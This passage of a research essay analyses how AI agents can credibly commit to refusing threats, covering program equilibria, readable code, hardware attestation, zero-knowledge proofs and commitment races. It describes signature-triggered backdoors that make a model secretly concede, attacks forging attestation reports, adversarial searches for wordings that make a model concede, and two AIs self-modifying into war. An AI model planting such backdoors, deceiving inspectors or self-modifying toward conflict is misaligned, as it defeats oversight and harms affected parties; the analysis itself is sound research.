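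To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium and take the actions *a*₁ and *a*₂, and let *x* be a best reply to *a*₂ for player 1. Player 1 could switch to a program that takes *x* but looks the same to player 2, whose program would then receive the same belief and still take *a*₂. In an equilibrium this switch can't be profitable, so *a*₁ must already be a best reply to *a*₂. The same argument applies to player 2. Conversely, programs that ignore their input still sustain every pure Nash equilibrium.

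In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is then the only outcome left. In the threat game, peace and successful extortion both remain possible, but disclosure no longer gives the defender a reason to refuse.

Suppose that every refusing program has a conceding twin that the rival cannot tell apart from it. The rival's program has to treat the two alike. If it threatens neither, the defender gets 0 with both. If it threatens both, the defender loses 10,000 with the refusing program and 1,000 with its twin. Conceding therefore weakly dominates refusing, just as it did when nobody could read the programs. Even with a 1% chance of a threat, the defender does better by 90 on average with the conceding twin. A rival that works this out has little reason to believe that the defender will refuse.

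Making the rival's code more readable doesn't help. Duclaux and colleagues also prove a one-sided version, in which only one player has undetectable deviations. In equilibrium, that player's action must still be a best reply to what the other does.

The definition requires every program to have a twin for every action, so it is not met if there is even one refusing program that no conceding program can imitate. This suggests that an honest defender should look for one program whose appearance guarantees a refusal, without having to make every possible program transparent.

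### Transparency and cooperation in experiments

Duclaux and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma to study partial transparency. Their eight programs included CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other lost 1.

Each program received a belief about its opponent and cooperated if the belief gave enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with. The researchers call the required probability the program's caution. They built some beliefs to give more probability to programs that act like the true opponent, and others to give more probability to programs whose code has a similar structure.

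The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.5 leaves about as much uncertainty as there would be with three equally likely programs. They tried 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which successful programs spread.

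Cooperation appeared suddenly. At a caution of 0.8 with beliefs about behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 there was also a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution | Lowest transparency with full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
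| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

With beliefs about code structure, a transparency of 0.07 was enough for cooperation at a caution of 0.5, but programs that required certainty again needed full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges, where they cycled without settling. At full transparency, all 1,000 starting populations reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

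Some of this depends on pairings whose outcomes are still open, where the researchers assumed that the proof searches fail. If the searches succeed instead, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation at full transparency. Cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

The thresholds are a poor guide to how much a defender must disclose, because nobody wrote any of the eight programs to imitate another. A dishonest defender can write a new program to match whatever the rival examines. If the rival compares code structure, the defender can copy the structure of a refusing program and change one line.

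### Weights and readable rules

Disclosing a network's weights does not show a reader when the model concedes, because the weights are billions of numbers that look meaningless. By reading the weights, no one could tell a model that refuses every threat from one that concedes to a particular kind.

According to the essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, early discussions of AI safety often imagined systems with elegant designs that others could read, but systems produced by today's training methods may be as opaque to each other as human brains. The essay compares the problem to understanding the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons but which we still mostly don't understand. A commenter replied that biologists have the worm's wiring diagram but not the strengths of its connections. A rival with an AI's weights has an advantage over the biologists because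 it can run the network, though each run shows only how the network responds to one message.

Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. One method uses digital signatures. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a signature made with the planter's secret key, and finding such an input without the key is as hard as forging the signature. An inspector who can only send the model messages therefore can't efficiently detect the backdoor. For some simple kinds of model, there are also backdoors that an inspector can't efficiently detect even with all the weights.

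A dishonest defender could disclose the weights of a model that refuses every threat the rival tries but has a backdoor that makes it concede when a message carries a secret signature. When a real threat arrived, other software on the defender's side would add the signature to the message, and the model would concede with its weights unchanged. The supplier that trained the model could also plant such a backdoor without the defender's knowledge and sell the signing key to the rival.

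The small program described earlier, which controls every transfer, is much easier to check. A proof can cover every possible message. Whatever is hidden in the network, it can only send this program a transfer request.

If the network decides which messages count as threats, a backdoor could still make it miss a real one. The program is safer with a rule that doesn't depend on the network, such as never transferring more than 100 in total to anyone outside a fixed list. A rival outside the list could then gain at most 100 from a threat that costs it 500 to carry out. By the formula *G*/(*G* + *L*), believing there is a one-in-six chance of refusal would deter the rival. But the rule would also prevent the defender from paying a stranger 5,000 for urgent repairs to a dam.

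*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses simple automatic mechanisms of this sort. Outsiders can understand them, but the intelligent agent that set them up may have left itself a way around them. For example, the defender might have a second account that the program doesn't control, or a friend who will pay on its behalf.

### Hardware that reports what it is running

A trusted execution environment is a feature of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It can also tell outsiders which program it has loaded. This is called remote attestation, and it works roughly as follows:

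1. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the software as it loads.
2. It signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that it derives from a secret in the chip.
3. The rival checks the report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists what the rival must check. The manufacturer's certificates must validate the signature, and the fingerprint must match a program the rival already trusts. The report must also contain a random number the rival has just chosen, so that the defender can't reuse an old report. The fingerprint only identifies the program, so the rival still needs a proof or tests to know what it does.

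Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which now support attestation too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much protection slows models down on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. With good settings, the slowdown was about 1–3% when models answered requests and 10–13% during training. With poor settings, the slowdown in answering requests rose to 30–40%. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a complete attestation of a processor and a GPU took about 1.2 seconds. The rival could therefore ask for a new report every few seconds, and performance overhead is not a serious obstacle.

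Trust is a bigger problem than speed. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the protection works. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the manufacturer knows the signing key or the secret behind it, so the rival has to trust the manufacturer. A rival that suspects the manufacturer of siding with the defender would learn little from a report. The chip and its built-in software also have to be free of serious flaws. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the signing keys of one generation of AMD server chips.

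Physical access makes forgery easier still. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. By watching for repeats, they recovered a signing key from an Intel machine with fully trusted status. With such a key, they could sign reports for software that had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check with an attestation from a different computer.

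Chuang and colleagues note that Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and that Intel can't fix existing processors with an update. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a wider trend towards designs that give up resistance to physical attacks for speed. Cloud customers can choose a provider they trust to guard its machines. The rival has a harder problem, because the party it suspects of cheating owns the machine.

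The defender could therefore put its transfer program on a machine in someone else's data centre. To let the rival check this, Sakurai proposes that the organisation guarding the machine sign a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, which the rival compares with the one in the attestation. This adds only about five milliseconds. The rival then has to trust the organisation to keep the defender's engineers away from the machine, and the defender has to trust it not to help the rival.

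Even a perfect attestation covers only one machine. The defender could run the refusing program on that machine and concede from another. To prevent this, the attested program could create the only key that can authorise a transfer and never let it leave the protected memory. Any payment would then have to go through that program. If somebody switched the machine off, the defender couldn't pay at all, which has the same effect as refusing. This works for money in a digital account, but not if the rival wants something that people can do by hand, such as opening a gate.

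### Proofs that a particular model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets the rival check a computation without trusting the machine that ran it or seeing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for AI models. The defender first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. When the rival sends a message, the defender runs the model and produces a proof that the reply came from the committed weights.

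To make the proof, the defender writes the whole run as equations between whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a long sum. The sumcheck method reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. The checker sends a random challenge in each round, and a false sum is overwhelmingly unlikely to pass. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the defender proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct values.

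The security rests on cryptographic assumptions instead of a chip manufacturer. Checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds, but producing one is expensive. Xia and colleagues collected these figures, among others (a token is a word or part of a word):

| System | Model | Speed of proving |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 174 tokens a minute |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens a minute |
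| zkLLM | A model with 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens of input |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second |

Xia and colleagues warn that the figures come from different hardware and different security levels, so they aren't directly comparable. The last figure comes from the company that makes the system. If that figure holds for other models, proofs could soon be fast enough for ordinary conversations.

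Weaker checks are faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that a proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. The paper's own method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run and about 12 milliseconds to check it. This method reveals only the values along a path through the network, so each check covers a small part of the computation.

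These proofs let the rival test the model without having a copy of it. The defender answers the rival's test messages on its own computers and proves that the same committed model wrote every answer. But each proof is about a computation that has already finished, so the defender could use the committed model for the tests and a different one to answer the real threat.

One solution is for the defender to keep its money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that enforces its own rules, and have it release funds only with a proof that the committed model approved the transfer. Even a proof that takes 15 minutes would be acceptable for large, rare payments. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* similarly suggested that checking a network's behaviour might be enough if its owner commits, for example through a blockchain, to using that network.

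The other option is to punish cheating afterwards. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, note that most deployed systems relied on monitoring and penalties because proofs required too many resources. They warn that penalties fail when a single violation is profitable enough. In the running example, suppose the defender puts up a deposit that it forfeits if it concedes. Conceding to a binding threat would save it 9,000, so a smaller deposit wouldn't keep it from conceding.

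### Changes after the inspection

The defender has the strongest reason to change its program just after the rival has committed to a threat, because conceding then saves it 9,000, while changing the program earlier gains it nothing. Suppose the rival receives a valid attestation at 12:00 and commits at 12:01. If the defender's operators can install a program by 12:05 that concedes, the rival gets its 1,000. A rival that expects this won't be deterred by even a genuine attestation.

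In the running example, a rival that is certain about the program still makes the threat if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that somebody will override the program and pay. Smaller doubts also add up. Suppose the rival is 95% sure that it has understood the code, 90% sure that this code is running and 80% sure that nobody will override it. If these doubts are independent and any failure leads to a concession, the rival is about 68% sure of a refusal, barely above the two-thirds level below which it would make the threat.

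A model that refused threats in March may no longer refuse them in June if it has been retrained, even if nobody intended the change. The defender can prove which training it carried out, but Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Such a proof would show that the developers followed the declared procedure, but the rival would still have to find out whether the new model refuses threats.

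Developers also replace their models altogether, and a promise by one model doesn't bind the next. The small transfer program helps because it can stay the same, along with its fingerprint, while the developers retrain or replace the model behind it. The rival then doesn't need to inspect the program again after every model update.

Operators are harder to deal with because there are good reasons to let them intervene. Askell and colleagues want Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning, because training may leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. But if the operators can order a payment, the rival can threaten them instead of the AI.

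A possible compromise is to let the operators stop transfers but not order them. They could still shut down a defender that was giving away too much, and the rival would gain nothing by pressuring them. But the program may block a payment that would save lives, and nobody could overrule it. The operators could instead be allowed to change the program after 30 days' notice. That protects against a rival that can't keep its threat going that long, but a more patient one would set a later deadline.

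An inspection can also miss changes that the defender made beforehand. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of an agent that secretly alters something in its surroundings before making itself fully readable. The defender might have told an ally to pay any ransom on its behalf, and the defender's code would not show this.

### What the rival can do with the code

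The more the defender discloses, the more easily the rival can find a message that makes the defender concede. Even a working copy without the weights lets the rival test many wordings. With the weights, the rival can also calculate which changes to a message bring the network closer to conceding.

Evidence that the disclosed program is the one running also helps a rival exploit any flaw in it. If the rival finds a threat wording that makes its copy concede, it knows the same wording will probably work on the defender. An honest defender with a small flaw could therefore be safer disclosing less, although a rival that knows less is also harder to convince.

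Sun and colleagues describe a similar case on blockchains, where traders already submit their orders as small programs. Whoever arranges the orders can simulate them in advance and insert their own trade just before or after, at the trader's expense. Sun and colleagues expect that some AI agents will refuse to be simulated or to have their parameters shared.

The defender can limit the danger by disclosing only the transfer program, with its proof, and keeping the network private. That works if the transfer program's rule doesn't depend on the network. Otherwise the rival has good reason to ask about the network as well.

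A trusted third party could inspect the network and report only whether it refuses to concede to threats. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AI systems could jointly build a more capable system to judge their commitments, though running it might take more resources than the agreements are worth. Sun and colleagues warn that a mediator could take bribes to misreport an agent's parameters, since no single agent could prove that the mediator had cheated.

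Schlegel and Sun study AI agents that can prove they will forget what they have seen. Such an agent could replace the third party. In one of their examples, a buyer wants to see a secret before paying for it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. An agent solves this problem by inspecting the secret inside a trusted execution environment and losing its memory of it if there is no sale.

The defender has a similar difficulty, because the rival won't believe that the defender will refuse threats until it inspects the program, and may exploit the program after inspecting it. The rival could send an AI inspector into protected hardware to search the program for wordings of a threat that would make it concede. The hardware would report to the rival only whether the inspector had found one, and then delete the inspector's memory. It could send any such wording only to the defender, who could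 then repair the program and ask for another inspection.

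## Making the refusal common knowledge before a threat is made

Suppose the defender has installed a program that refuses threats, and has good evidence that this program is the one that will act. The rival still has to see the evidence and believe it before deciding whether to threaten. A rival that is already certain the defender will concede may dismiss the evidence as a mistake, or never look at it.

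### When the rival sees the program perfectly

In the simplest case, the defender commits to a program first, and the rival sees it before choosing whether to make a binding threat. The rival makes the threat only if the program would concede, so the defender installs one that refuses.

When both sides submitted their programs at the same time, extortion and peace were both equilibria. Extortion would still be an equilibrium here if the rival planned to threaten no matter what it saw, because the defender would then do best to concede. But after seeing a refusal, the rival would lose 500 by following this plan. Game theorists exclude such plans by requiring subgame perfection, which means that each player must choose its best option at every point the game could reach. Peace is then the only outcome, unless the rival had committed itself to threatening before it saw the defender's program.

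### A small chance of error

The defender's advantage here comes from moving first and being seen to do so. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates this advantage if players use pure strategies, meaning they don't choose at random. If every signal can occur after every action, and the second player has a single best reply to each action, the pure equilibria are the same as if both players moved at the same time.

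Suppose the rival's inspection is right 99% of the time, whichever program the defender has. The threat game then has two pure equilibrium outcomes. In one, the defender refuses and the rival never threatens. In the other, the defender concedes and the rival always threatens, even if its inspection reports a refusal, because it is certain that the defender concedes and treats the report as an error. The defender knows the rival will threaten regardless of the report, and that it would then lose 10,000 by refusing but only 1,000 by conceding, so it installs the conceding program, as the rival expected.

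A more accurate inspection wouldn't help, because under Bayes' rule a credence of zero stays at zero. The same two outcomes remained when undetectable deviations made the rival's evidence uninformative. Disclosure still allows peace but no longer rules out extortion.

Peace is even more fragile if a refusing program makes the defender lose something when nobody threatens it. Suppose the defender loses 10 because the program sometimes blocks an honest trade. If the rival saw the program perfectly, the defender would give up 10 to avoid losing 1,000. With noise, peace is no longer a pure equilibrium, and extortion is the only one left. If the rival never threatened, the defender would save 10 by switching to a conceding program, and then the rival would want to threaten.

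### Equilibria in which the players randomise

Van Damme and Hurkens replied to Bagwell in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997). They showed that his game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose partly at random. When the noise is small, the outcome of this equilibrium is close to the outcome under perfect observation.

The threat game with the extra cost of 10 has such an equilibrium too. With inspections that are 99% accurate, the defender installs the refusing program with a probability of about 99.5%. The rival never threatens after a report of a refusal, and threatens about 1.1% of the time after a report of a concession. Because so few defenders concede, exactly two thirds of the reports of a concession are errors, and the rival expects the same payoff from threatening as from doing nothing. The defender loses about 11 on average with either program, so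 it has no reason to change its probabilities either. The rival destroys the 10,000 about once in 9,000 games.

But extortion is still an equilibrium, and there is a third in which the defender refuses only about 2% of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens also developed a theory in which rational players select the equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. However, *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reports that, in Oechssler and Schlag's study of Bagwell's example, almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they considered led to the outcome without a first-mover advantage.

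*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves more generally that, for any number of players, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise. The result requires that the payoffs have no special coincidences, such as ties. In the original threat game, the defender gets 0 with either program if there is no threat, and the extra cost of 10 breaks this tie.

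### Doubt makes evidence useful

Bagwell's result requires the rival to be certain, before it looks at the evidence, of what the defender has done. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think this is unlikely in practice, since people nearly always have some doubt about another player's rationality, preferences or beliefs. If the rival has any doubt, the evidence may be useful to it, which gives the defender a reason to influence what the rival sees.

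In the threat game, if inspections are 99% accurate, a report that the AI will refuse deters any rival who initially thought refusal more than about 2% likely. If inspections are 90% accurate, the report deters only rivals who initially thought refusal more than about 18% likely.

Maggi (1999) studied a first mover with private information in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that this private information restores the value of commitment even in pure equilibria, because the second player no longer knows in advance what the first will do. For example, suppose 5% of defenders refuse whatever the consequences, and the rival can't tell which ones. If a 99% accurate inspection reports a refusal, that is now enough to deter the rival.

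A few defenders known to refuse whatever the consequences could protect the rest, if inspections are accurate. A defender without such principles would lose 990 on average with a conceding program, because the rival would recognise it 99% of the time and threaten. With a refusing program it would lose only 100 on average, because the rival would mistake it for a conceding program only 1% of the time. So this defender refuses too, and extortion is no longer an equilibrium.

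Evidence that a conceding defender could never produce would also overturn the rival's certainty that the defender will concede. Bagwell's result doesn't apply to such evidence, because it requires every signal to be possible after every action. No conceding program has a valid proof that it refuses, so a rival that checks such a proof can't dismiss it as an error, however sure it was of a concession. The defender doesn't have to produce the proof every time. If the defender fails to produce it less than 10% of the time, a refusing program loses the defender less than 1,000 on average, even if the rival threatens whenever there is no proof.

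Evidence that the defender is running the program covered by the proof can be forged, so a rival that is certain the defender will concede can still dismiss both the proof and the evidence.

### The laboratory test

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin. A leader could push for its favourite outcome or settle for less. If it pushed and the follower gave way, the leader earned 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40. If the follower resisted, the leader earned only 1.60 and the follower 0.80. If the leader settled, the follower's best response gave the leader 3.20 and the follower 4.80.

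In the versions with noise, the leader wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the other one on the outside. The follower had to decide before opening the envelope. Players kept their roles but met a new partner in each round.

With any noise at all, the only pure equilibrium is for every leader to settle. The table shows how many pushed instead.

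| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders | Pushed in the first round | Pushed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, five rounds | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1%, five rounds | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10%, five rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Followers mostly treated the signal as fact. When the envelope indicated a push, they resisted in only 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5%. In the version without noise, they resisted 10.4% of pushes. Leaders learned that followers believed the signal, and more of them pushed. (Huck and Müller think the players without noise got bored, which would explain why some stopped pushing.)

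This favors disclosure, since real players don't seem to dismiss evidence as Bagwell's equilibrium requires. But they needed practice. With 10% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders in the five-round session settled in the first round. A defender may face only one serious threat, so it may get no practice. It also has much more to lose than the students did. A leader who pushed and met resistance earned 1.60 marks less than by settling, whereas a defender who refuses a binding threat loses 9,000 more than by conceding.

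### Rivals that would rather not look

A small cost of looking can have the same effect as noise. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests such as lobbying, in which a follower can pay to see how much effort the leader has made. If the leader plays a pure strategy, the follower can work out the effort in advance and has no reason to pay anything to look. Knowing this, the leader behaves as if both moved at once.

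Choosing its effort at random would give the follower a reason to look, but the leader can't keep randomizing in these contests because one level of effort is always better for it than any other. In games with only a few possible actions, such as the threat game, mixed equilibria can preserve the value of commitment if looking lowers the follower's payoff by a small enough amount. Morgan and Várdy's later paper, *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), extends the negative result to many standard games in economics. It also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

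In the threat game, it is easy to work out when reading the defender's code is worth the cost. Let *q* be the rival's credence in a refusal and *k* the cost of reading. Reading saves the rival from losing 500 on a threat that the defender would refuse, and lets it collect 1,000 that it might have been too cautious to demand. Reading is therefore worthwhile only if

*k* < 500*q* and *k* < 1000(1 − *q*).

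If reading lowers the rival's payoff by 50, the rival reads only if its credence that the defender will refuse is between 10% and 95%. Above 95% it leaves the defender alone without reading, and below 10% it threatens without reading, which is a disaster for a defender that really refuses. Such a defender should make its evidence as easy to check as possible. With a short program and a ready-made proof, reading might lower the rival's payoff by only 1, and even a rival with a credence of 0.3% would find it worthwhile.

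The rival has more reason to inspect the model if even the developers aren't sure what they have built. Morgan and Várdy compare contests with tournaments, in which the follower can pay to see the leader's result, which depends on both effort and luck. A long jumper, for example, sees how far the previous one jumped. Luck makes the result worth knowing even if the follower can predict the effort, so commitment keeps its full value when the price of looking is low enough. Similarly, a rival may be sure that the developers tried to train an AI model to refuse and still want to inspect it, since training doesn't always work.

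A rival might also avoid reading the code because it would lose out if it were known to have read it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer give an example of two firms choosing how much to produce. When both firms know that the second can't see the first's choice, each earns 6. When both know that the second can see it, the first produces more and the second earns only 2. The second firm earns less because the first knows its choice will be seen, not because of the information itself.

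Suppose that in the threat game, a rival that doesn't read the defender's code always threatens. Let *r* be the probability that the rival will read it. When the defender chooses its program, it expects to lose 10,000(1 − *r*) by refusing and 1,000 by conceding. It therefore refuses only if it is more than 90% sure that the rival will read the code. If the rival convinces the defender that there is a 15% chance it won't read it, the defender installs a conceding program. The rival can then secretly read the code, see that the program concedes, and collect 1,000.

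This trick fails if the defender can be sure that the rival will read its program. For example, the defender could trade only with systems that have first loaded and checked its refusal program. A rival that trades with the defender then can't plausibly claim not to have seen the program. Posting the code on a website is weaker, because a rival can avoid visiting it.

### Why confirmations may not add up

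The defender might instead send the rival a notice of its policy, ask for a confirmation, confirm that it received the confirmation, and so on. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows that a long exchange like this can still be very different from common knowledge. Two players have to coordinate their actions, but only one learns which of two games they are playing. Their computers automatically send messages and confirmations, each with a small chance of getting lost. Even after many messages have arrived, the players can't safely switch to the action that would suit them both.

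The argument carries over to the threat game if the defender can still change its mind after the exchange. Suppose there is a 51% chance that the defender has no refusal policy and always concedes, and a 49% chance that it has a refusal policy it can follow or ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses the same probabilities for its two games. If the defender has a policy, its computer sends a notice. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

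1. A rival that receives nothing is about 99% sure that the defender has no policy, because a lost notice is so unlikely. It threatens.
2. A defender that sends a notice but gets no confirmation doesn't know which message got lost. The notice is slightly more likely, since a confirmation can get lost only if the notice arrived. There is therefore at least a 50% chance that the rival will threaten, so the defender concedes.
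3. A rival that receives the notice, confirms it and hears nothing more faces the same uncertainty. Its confirmation probably got lost, in which case the defender concedes. The rival's credence in a refusal is therefore below one half, which is too low to deter it, and it threatens.
4. The same reasoning applies to the defender's next message, the rival's next confirmation, and so on without end.

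After 100 confirmations, the rival knows about the policy, the defender knows that the rival knows, and so on for many levels. Yet under this argument, the rival still threatens and the defender still concedes. The argument assumes that each side is certain the other reasons this way at every step. People who have exchanged even three confirmations would probably stop worrying, but two AI systems might follow the argument further than people.

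The defender can break the chain at the second step by fixing its program before it sends the notice. If the program refuses whether or not a confirmation arrives, a rival that receives convincing notice knows that a threat would fail. The remaining danger is that the notice gets lost and the rival makes a threat. The defender then loses 100 on average, compared with 1,000 from paying. A rule such as "refuse only if the rival has confirmed receipt" would undo this, because the rival could withhold confirmation and still get paid.

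Public disclosure also avoids the chain, because if both sides inspect the program together and each can see the other watching, no last message could have been lost. With more than two parties, all of them have to be present at the same time. According to *Faulty Communication*, which studies variations on Rubinstein's game, the problem persists when players meet publicly but never all at once. A defender with three rivals therefore can't replace one meeting of all four with a series of meetings that each leave someone out.

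### Disclosing secrets only to some rivals

Disclosure can also reveal information the defender would rather keep secret. Staying silent may not protect the defender, because the rival can draw conclusions from silence. Suppose half of all defenders refuse, and nine out of ten of those can prove it and do. Only about 9% of the defenders that prove nothing are then ones that refuse, so the rival threatens them. Economists call this effect unravelling. Those with the best news disclose it, which makes silence look worse, so those with the next best news disclose theirs, until everyone acts as if all the information were public.

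Unravelling can fail if disclosure is costly, if some players may be unable to prove anything, or if proving one fact exposes another. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example of the last problem. Two countries are about to fight over some territory. One could avoid the war by letting inspectors see that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The other country would launch a surprise attack if it knew the weak point, but wouldn't risk one on a guess. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if the other country thinks it is probably weak, they go to war.

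DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure depend on the other side's commitments. The strong country would admit the inspectors only if the other country had bound itself not to attack the weak point. A defender's weak point might be a wording that makes its network concede. The defender could let a rival inspect the network only if the rival's program was bound not to use any such wording.

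In their model, each player first learns its own private information, called its type, and then submits a commitment device. The device reads the other players' devices and decides which action the player takes and which other players learn its type.

Their main theorem describes what such devices can achieve. A payoff is feasible if some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's type, produces it. It is interim individually rational if no player could do better on its own, knowing only its own type, while the others punished it. For each player *j* and each type *t*ⱼ it might have, this means

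*x*ⱼ(*t*ⱼ) ≥ max E[*u*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ⱼ, τ)].

Here *x*ⱼ is the payoff the player gets under the plan, and the maximum is over its own actions *a*ⱼ. E is the average over the other players' types, and τ is their punishment, which may depend on those types. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational.

To sustain a chosen outcome, the players submit matching devices that tell each other the players' types and carry out the plan. If one player submits a different device, the others share their types only with each other and punish that player. As in Kalai and colleagues' construction, each device responds to the other devices themselves, so no decision depends on itself.

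An earlier theorem by Forges covered players who couldn't prove their private information, and it allowed only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying about their type. This restriction matters in the reservoir example because only the rival knows whether flooding the valley would earn it 300 or lose it 500. If the defender paid 1,000 to every rival that claimed the reservoir was profitable, every rival would make that claim.

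The rival could prove the claim by opening its accounts. But the accounts would also show that it would accept a little over 300, so it might prefer to keep them closed. A conditional device lets it open them only to a defender whose program will pay the full 1,000 if the reservoir is profitable. The honest rival then gets 1,000 instead of 300, the defender loses 1,000 instead of 10,000, and an extorter gets nothing.

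The theorem makes the strong assumptions that players agree on how likely each type was at the start, share a source of random numbers they all trust, submit their devices at the same time, and can't fake what they disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and the ability to commit that these assumptions require. Like Tennenholtz's theorem, theirs allows many outcomes. Successful extortion can meet both of its conditions, so the devices don't ensure that a rival leaves the defender alone.

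The devices in the proof have to match exactly. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that responds to what the others do, extending Oesterheld's simulating program. With a small probability ε it discloses its type unconditionally, and otherwise it simulates the others to see whether they disclose and cooperate. Shared random numbers ensure that the simulations end. A player can gain a little by submitting something else, but at most

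*ū*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where *ū* is the largest payoff any player can get. If that is 1,000, the limit is about 20 for ε = 0.01 and about 108 for ε = 0.05.

For a defender with a dangerous secret, the unconditional disclosures could matter more than this small gain. With ε = 0.01, the defender reveals the secret one time in a hundred even to a rival that hasn't committed to anything, and it can't take the secret back.

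Sharing the source code could also reveal all of an agent's private information before any device has made a decision. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module hidden from the other side. Or copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure box, much like the AI inspector in protected hardware, and report only what the devices agree to disclose. Either way, each agent has to understand the other's commitments, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained neural networks could do this unless their developers coordinated.

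A defender should therefore disclose its refusal program and the proof to everyone. If it showed the program only to rivals that had made suitable commitments, a rival that had made none would never see the refusal and might threaten. The defender can still set conditions for disclosing the network behind the program and proof.

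## When the rival commits first

A defender that shows everyone its refusal program and the proof may still be too late. Suppose the rival has already published this program, with good evidence that it is the one that will act:

```
return threaten
```

The rival's program ignores the defender's code, so proof that the defender will refuse cannot change what the program does. A defender that decides by consequences will concede, because conceding loses 1,000 and refusing would now lose 10,000.

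The threat game has two equilibria, peace and extortion, and the side that visibly commits first gets the one it prefers, which is worth 1,000 to it. Readable code doesn't determine who commits first, and it can create new opportunities for extortion. In their review of this research, Lin and colleagues note that players who can simulate each other may end up worse off because simulation enables new threats.

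### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that competition to commit first could end in disaster. The argument is about "consequentialists", by which he means agents that look only at the expected consequences of their options and don't care how those options came about. It goes roughly like this:

1. A consequentialist makes a threat if it thinks the victim might give in and won't retaliate.
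2. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it is worried enough about its reputation.
3. When two consequentialists meet, the one that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins.
4. Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible, before it learns of a commitment that would make it give way.
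5. An agent that commits early knows less and has had less time to think.
6. Two early commitments may turn out to be incompatible, and then both sides do what they committed to do.

"First" here refers to how much each agent had learned about the other when it decided, not to clock time. If the defender publishes its code on Monday and the rival commits on Friday without having read it, the defender gained nothing by publishing earlier.

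Kokotajlo gives an example of two advanced AIs that each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the threshold. Years later they meet and end up at war.

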